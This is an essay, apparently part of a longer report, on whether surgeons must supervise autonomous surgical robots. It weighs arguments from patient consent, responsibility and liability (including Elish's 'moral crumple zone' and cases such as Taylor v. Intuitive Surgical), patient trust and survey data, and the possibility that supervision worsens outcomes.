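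Permissions are harder to interpret than refusals. "Don't remove my hand" needs little interpretation, but "treat anything that endangers my life" requires somebody to judge whether a lump does. Someone who agreed to the removal of "any tumour" probably wasn't picturing the loss of their whole stomach, which some experts recommend for a stromal tumour right beside the gullet. More detailed instructions would soon become unmanageable. Covering five kinds of finding, each in three possible places and at two levels of urgency, would take 30 questions, and few patients awaiting gallbladder removal would give each one careful thought.

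American law has sometimes given the surgeon wide discretion to fill such gaps. In Bennan v. Parsonnet (1912), Justice Garrison set aside a jury's verdict against a surgeon who had repaired a different hernia from the one his patient came in with. He reasoned that the law makes the surgeon the unconscious patient's representative if the patient has appointed nobody else. A representative has to work out what this patient would want in a situation neither of them foresaw. Software might learn to predict what the patient would agree to, but the patient still wouldn't have agreed to it.

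Still, the argument from consent doesn't require a surgeon to watch every movement. A robot could stop when it detected something its instructions didn't cover, and a clinician could come to the screen, read the patient's notes and decide. If nobody suitable were available, the robot could leave the finding alone and the patient could decide after waking up. That would respect the patient's choice, though it might mean a second anaesthetic. The arrangement fails if neither the robot nor anyone in the room detects the finding, or if the finding is an emergency and no clinician can get there in time.

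Patients also have to consent to the use of the robot. In *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues recommend telling patients how far AI is involved and asking separately whether their data may be reused, so that they can accept the treatment but refuse the reuse. In the German Robodoc case, the Federal Court of Justice held that a surgeon who uses a new method must warn the patient that it may have risks that are not yet known. The patient still lost her case because her doctors had told her about the risk of nerve damage.

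Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, adds that patients must understand who, or what, is operating. Vague descriptions of supervision are therefore a consent problem. A patient who agrees to an operation "under a surgeon's supervision" may expect the surgeon to be at the table, when the surgeon could be monitoring six robots from another city.

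### Who answers for the operation

Suppose a robot that learned from demonstrations cuts a patient's main bile duct. Its engineers never programmed that movement, the surgeon didn't choose it, and the hospital bought a device that a regulator had cleared. The engineers, the surgeon and the hospital can each say, with some justification, that they didn't intend the cut and couldn't have predicted it.

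In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for what that person could control and foresee. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its training in ways that neither its makers nor its operators can fully control or foresee, so there may be nobody to hold responsible. The argument from responsibility is that a named clinician must be in charge, because a patient who suffers harm deserves an explanation and some redress, and a robot can provide neither.

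The gap in responsibility is narrower than it first appears, because a manufacturer can be held responsible for selling a robot with a known injury rate even if it can't predict which patients will be injured. If the robot injures the bile duct in five of 10,000 test operations, the manufacturer knows to expect about one such injury in every 2,000. A hospital can likewise be held responsible for buying the robot, and a surgeon for recommending it. An injured patient may therefore be able to hold several parties responsible, and the difficulty is deciding what each should answer for.

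Holding one surgeon responsible for everything can be unjust, even if it is simpler. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame for a failure they could not really control, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although the automation had left them with a confusing situation at a critical moment.

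A supervising surgeon who keeps full responsibility but has no good way to check the robot could easily end up in the same position. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* warns that even with today's teleoperated robots, the surgeon's distance from the patient may delay recognition that the patient is deteriorating. It is unfair to blame a surgeon who is also supervising scissors that close faster than anyone can react. Doing so also doesn't protect future patients, because the surgeon could not have acted differently and the manufacturer has less reason to fix the robot.

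This objection shows that a name on a form isn't enough, but much of the argument still holds. Answering for an operation can mean explaining what happened, accepting blame or paying compensation, and one person needn't do all three. A surgeon can talk to the family, find out why the robot cut the duct and arrange the repair, without accepting blame for a cut they couldn't have stopped. The hospital or manufacturer can pay the compensation. New Zealand already compensates patients for many treatment injuries without requiring them to prove fault.

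Unlike other parts of responsibility, blame requires that the surgeon had real control. A surgeon can fairly be blamed for a wrong cut if they had time to see which tube the robot had selected, knew enough to recognise the mistake and approved the cut anyway. A hospital that wants its surgeons to take the blame for such errors has to give them the means to intervene.

### How liability falls now

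The law varies between countries, but a patient harmed in a robotic operation can usually bring a claim against three parties.

| Party | Usual basis for a claim | Example with the bile duct |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Care below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon | Approved the cut without checking which tube it was |
| Hospital | Negligence by its employees, or its own failures in training, staffing or maintenance | Assigned one surgeon to too many robots |
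| Manufacturer | A defect in the design, the production or the warnings | Knew that the software confused ducts in scarred tissue and didn't warn users |

Consent, responsibility and trust overlapped in the American case *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017). A man suffered serious complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with a da Vinci robot. It was the surgeon's first robotic operation without an experienced colleague overseeing him, and the patient was heavier than the manufacturer recommended. The Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital, as well as the surgeon, about the robot's dangers. The hospital had bought the robot and decided who could use it, so it needed the information too.

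In the United States, greater autonomy could have the perverse effect of making it harder for patients to sue a robot's manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the design of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most surgical robots are cleared through the 510(k) route, which doesn't give the same protection, but robots that make their own decisions, rather than only copying the surgeon's hand movements, may need the stricter review. The surgeon and the hospital would then be easier to sue than the manufacturer, which is roughly the arrangement Elish warned about.

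In the European Union, by contrast, a new product liability directive treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if one is likely but too technically complex for the patient to prove. The directive will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Congdon (2026), in *AI in the OR*, describes liability for an autonomous system's failure as unresolved. She quotes a surgeon from a focus group who said that responsibility ultimately "falls on the shoulders" of the surgeon. This attitude is understandable in someone used to holding the instruments. If surgeons still feel this way about machines they can't control, they may accept blame that a court would assign to others.

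### Trust and care

Having an operation means being unconscious while someone cuts into your body. Many patients want this done by a person who knows them and cares what happens to them, and they may value this for its own sake as well as for its effect on the result. If medicine should provide this kind of care, a clinician has to be involved.

Jacobs, a surgeon himself, describes having major surgery. He chose a surgeon who had done the operation many times, but he also valued the explanation beforehand, seeing the surgeon just before and after the operation, and being able to ask questions on the morning rounds. He calls this kind of reassurance irreplaceable.

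Everything on his list happened while he was awake. *Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age* similarly concludes that surgeon and patient establish trust mainly before and after the operation. A surgeon could do all of this even if a robot carried out the operation alone. Perhaps something would still be missing, because a surgeon also promises beforehand to look after the patient while the patient can't look after themselves. But a surgeon could keep that promise by handing over to a robot that does the job better, just as surgeons already leave the patient's breathing to the anaesthetist and a ventilator.

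Surveys suggest that most people are wary of autonomous surgery. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 59 per cent said they would not want an AI-based surgical robot used in their own care, while 40 per cent said they would. In the same survey, 65 per cent said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, so the reluctance seems to be partly about letting a machine operate.

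Stai and colleagues (2020) surveyed 264 visitors to the Minnesota State Fair and found that 55 per cent were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery. Visitors to a fair are not a representative sample. Wording also affected the answers to a separate question about diagnosing cancer: people were more likely to trust AI over a doctor if their version of the questionnaire had suggested that AI could make diagnoses.

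It isn't clear what people have in mind when they answer such questions. In the same survey, 88 per cent believed that partially autonomous surgery was already happening. The researchers counted this as a mistake, although bone-milling robots and the prostate water jet were already treating patients. Specialists also disagree about how autonomous surgical robots are. Jacobs writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4 autonomy, whereas Lee and colleagues placed none of the FDA-cleared robots they reviewed above Level 3.

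Surgeons' opinions are harder to summarise. The focus-group remark that Congdon quotes shows how one surgeon thinks about responsibility, but not how many surgeons would let a robot operate on them. Granados and colleagues state flatly that the public isn't ready for fully automated surgery, but they cite the record of a 2025 public meeting about AI, which can show people's reasons but not how common those reasons are.

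These preferences could change quickly, and the surveys above predate most of the recent experiments. In an opinion piece published by Itemlive (2025), the physician Robert Pearl predicts that patients will hesitate at first and then come to trust autonomous surgery, as Americans came to trust cash machines after worrying that their deposits would disappear. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody can undo a wrong cut the way a bank can refund a lost deposit. But he is probably right that a good record would win over many patients.

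Patients' preferences alone don't settle what hospitals should do. If most patients preferred tall surgeons, a hospital would still have no reason to employ only tall ones. A preference for a human surgeon matters more because it concerns who may touch the patient's body and on what terms, so a hospital should offer patients a human surgeon where it can. But that doesn't mean it should refuse the robot to patients who would rather have it.

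Trust can also be misplaced. Jacobs cites a study that found an association between industry payments to surgeons and greater use of surgical robots. The association doesn't prove that the payments changed anyone's decisions, but a patient who relies on a surgeon's advice about a robot would want to know about any such payments.

### If a machine alone were safer

Requiring a surgeon for any of these reasons could harm patients. Suppose a robot injures the bile duct in one operation per 1,000 when working alone, but in three per 1,000 with a supervising surgeon, because the surgeon sometimes overrules it when it is right. Requiring a surgeon would then injure 200 more people in 100,000 operations. It would be hard to justify the injury to one of them by saying that there had to be somebody to blame, or that other patients needed reassurance.

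Supervision could plausibly make results worse, since surgeons in the incision experiment often rejected correct suggestions. Granados and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were greatest in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the tasks were not surgical, but the pattern suggests that a surgeon who makes a mediocre robot safer may not do the same for an excellent one.

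The three ethical arguments are compatible with much of this. Consent requires a clinician to decide about matters outside the agreed plan, but not to overrule the robot's routine cuts. Responsibility requires that whoever answers for something has real control over it, and a manufacturer can have that control over the robot's movements. Patients who trust only a human supervisor could accept the extra risk for themselves, but the arguments can't justify imposing it on everyone else.

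So far, nobody has shown that any robot is safer operating on soft organs alone than with a surgeon supervising. Pearl's article in Itemlive proposes approving autonomous surgery only when it consistently matches expert clinicians. Meeting that standard would justify letting the robot operate. To justify removing the supervisor, researchers would also have to compare the robot alone with the robot plus a surgeon, because a robot that beats surgeons might do better still with one watching. Such a trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between one injury per 1,000 and three.

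### Surgeons as chief decision-makers

Granados and colleagues conclude that surgeons must remain the primary decision-makers. They propose that AI suggest several next steps, each with its probability of a good result, and that the surgeon choose one, change it if necessary and carry it out. According to King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026), Dasgupta said that surgeons must keep this role because safe surgery depends on a clear chain of authority.

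They give three reasons why AI is unlikely to take over the decisions, one of which is that liability will be ambiguous for as long as humans keep a role in the operating room. This is true, but it is a strange reason to keep humans there, because the ambiguity comes from mixing human and machine decisions. A law that made the manufacturer liable for everything a fully autonomous robot did would be at least as clear.

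Another reason is that AI trained on past data will perform poorly in emergencies, unusual cases and operations that nobody has done before. This is the most persuasive of the three reasons, and it fits the poor results of learned policies on abnormal anatomy. But it is a claim about performance, so it could stop being true if machines improve.

The third reason is that surgeons generally have the most information about the operation and understand it best, and authority in the operating room is organised around them. This is true of operating rooms today, but a surgeon who supervises from a console may know less about the patient's condition than the anaesthetist, and less about the robot's next move than its software could display.

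The proposed chain of command also has a drawback. Granados and colleagues would show the AI's output mainly to the core decision-makers and pass instructions on to the rest of the team, which would avoid confusion in an emergency. But they also want AI to help nurses and assistants speak up, and it is harder to question a decision without seeing what it was based on.

The journal published commentaries alongside the article, and its summary page describes each in a sentence. Singh and Kavoussi, of Northwell Health, accept that AI could standardise surgery and improve results, but want safeguards so that surgeons can still innovate and develop the judgement to oversee autonomous systems. That need is a reason to keep surgeons operating for the sake of future patients, even if today's patients would do as well without them. Russell Taylor, of Johns Hopkins University, says a human–robot team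 needs shared awareness of the situation, clear communication of the surgeon's intentions, and models of the individual patient that keep the robot within protective boundaries. A surgeon could fairly answer for the result under conditions close to these. Koutentakis and colleagues call for coordinated governance that aligns accountability with transparency, equity and other aims.

Judging by these summaries, the commentaries add conditions to the article's position but don't dispute it. None considers that a surgeon's decisions might make a good robot perform worse.

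### Two robots with equal outcomes

A thought experiment can separate the ethical arguments from the argument about safety. Two hospitals each use a robot to remove 1,000 gallbladders. In one, a surgeon supervises every operation. In the other, the robot works alone, with a surgical team nearby for emergencies. Each hospital has three bile duct injuries, and all other patient outcomes are equally good at both.

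If the hospitals use the same robot and have equal results, supervision has made no difference on balance, either because the surgeons never intervened or because their mistaken interventions cancelled out their successful ones. But if the supervised hospital has a worse robot, its surgeons may have prevented dozens of injuries to bring the total down to three.

Whether each hospital respected its patients' consent depends little on which robot it has and mainly on how it handled findings they hadn't discussed. If the unsupervised robot stopped and a clinician checked what the patient had agreed to, the patient has no complaint. If the robot removed something without permission or an emergency, the removal wronged the patient even if it was medically sensible, as did the St Paul surgeon's operation on the wrong ear. It would be equally wrong for a supervising surgeon to remove something in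 those circumstances.

Responsibility depends much more on why the results are equal. If surgeons repeatedly rescued a bad robot, they clearly had control over it and can fairly answer for the errors they had a real chance to stop. If their presence changed nothing, they may have had no real control, and making them answer for all three injuries could turn them into a "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for a system they had little control over. The hospital that runs the robot unsupervised has to name someone to explain any injuries and someone to pay for them, and it should do so before the first operation.

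Trust gives patients a reason to choose the hospital where surgeons supervise, and if outcomes are equal, the choice doesn't harm their health. But supervision takes up surgeons' time, and some people who say in surveys that they want a human surgeon might change their minds if it meant a longer wait.
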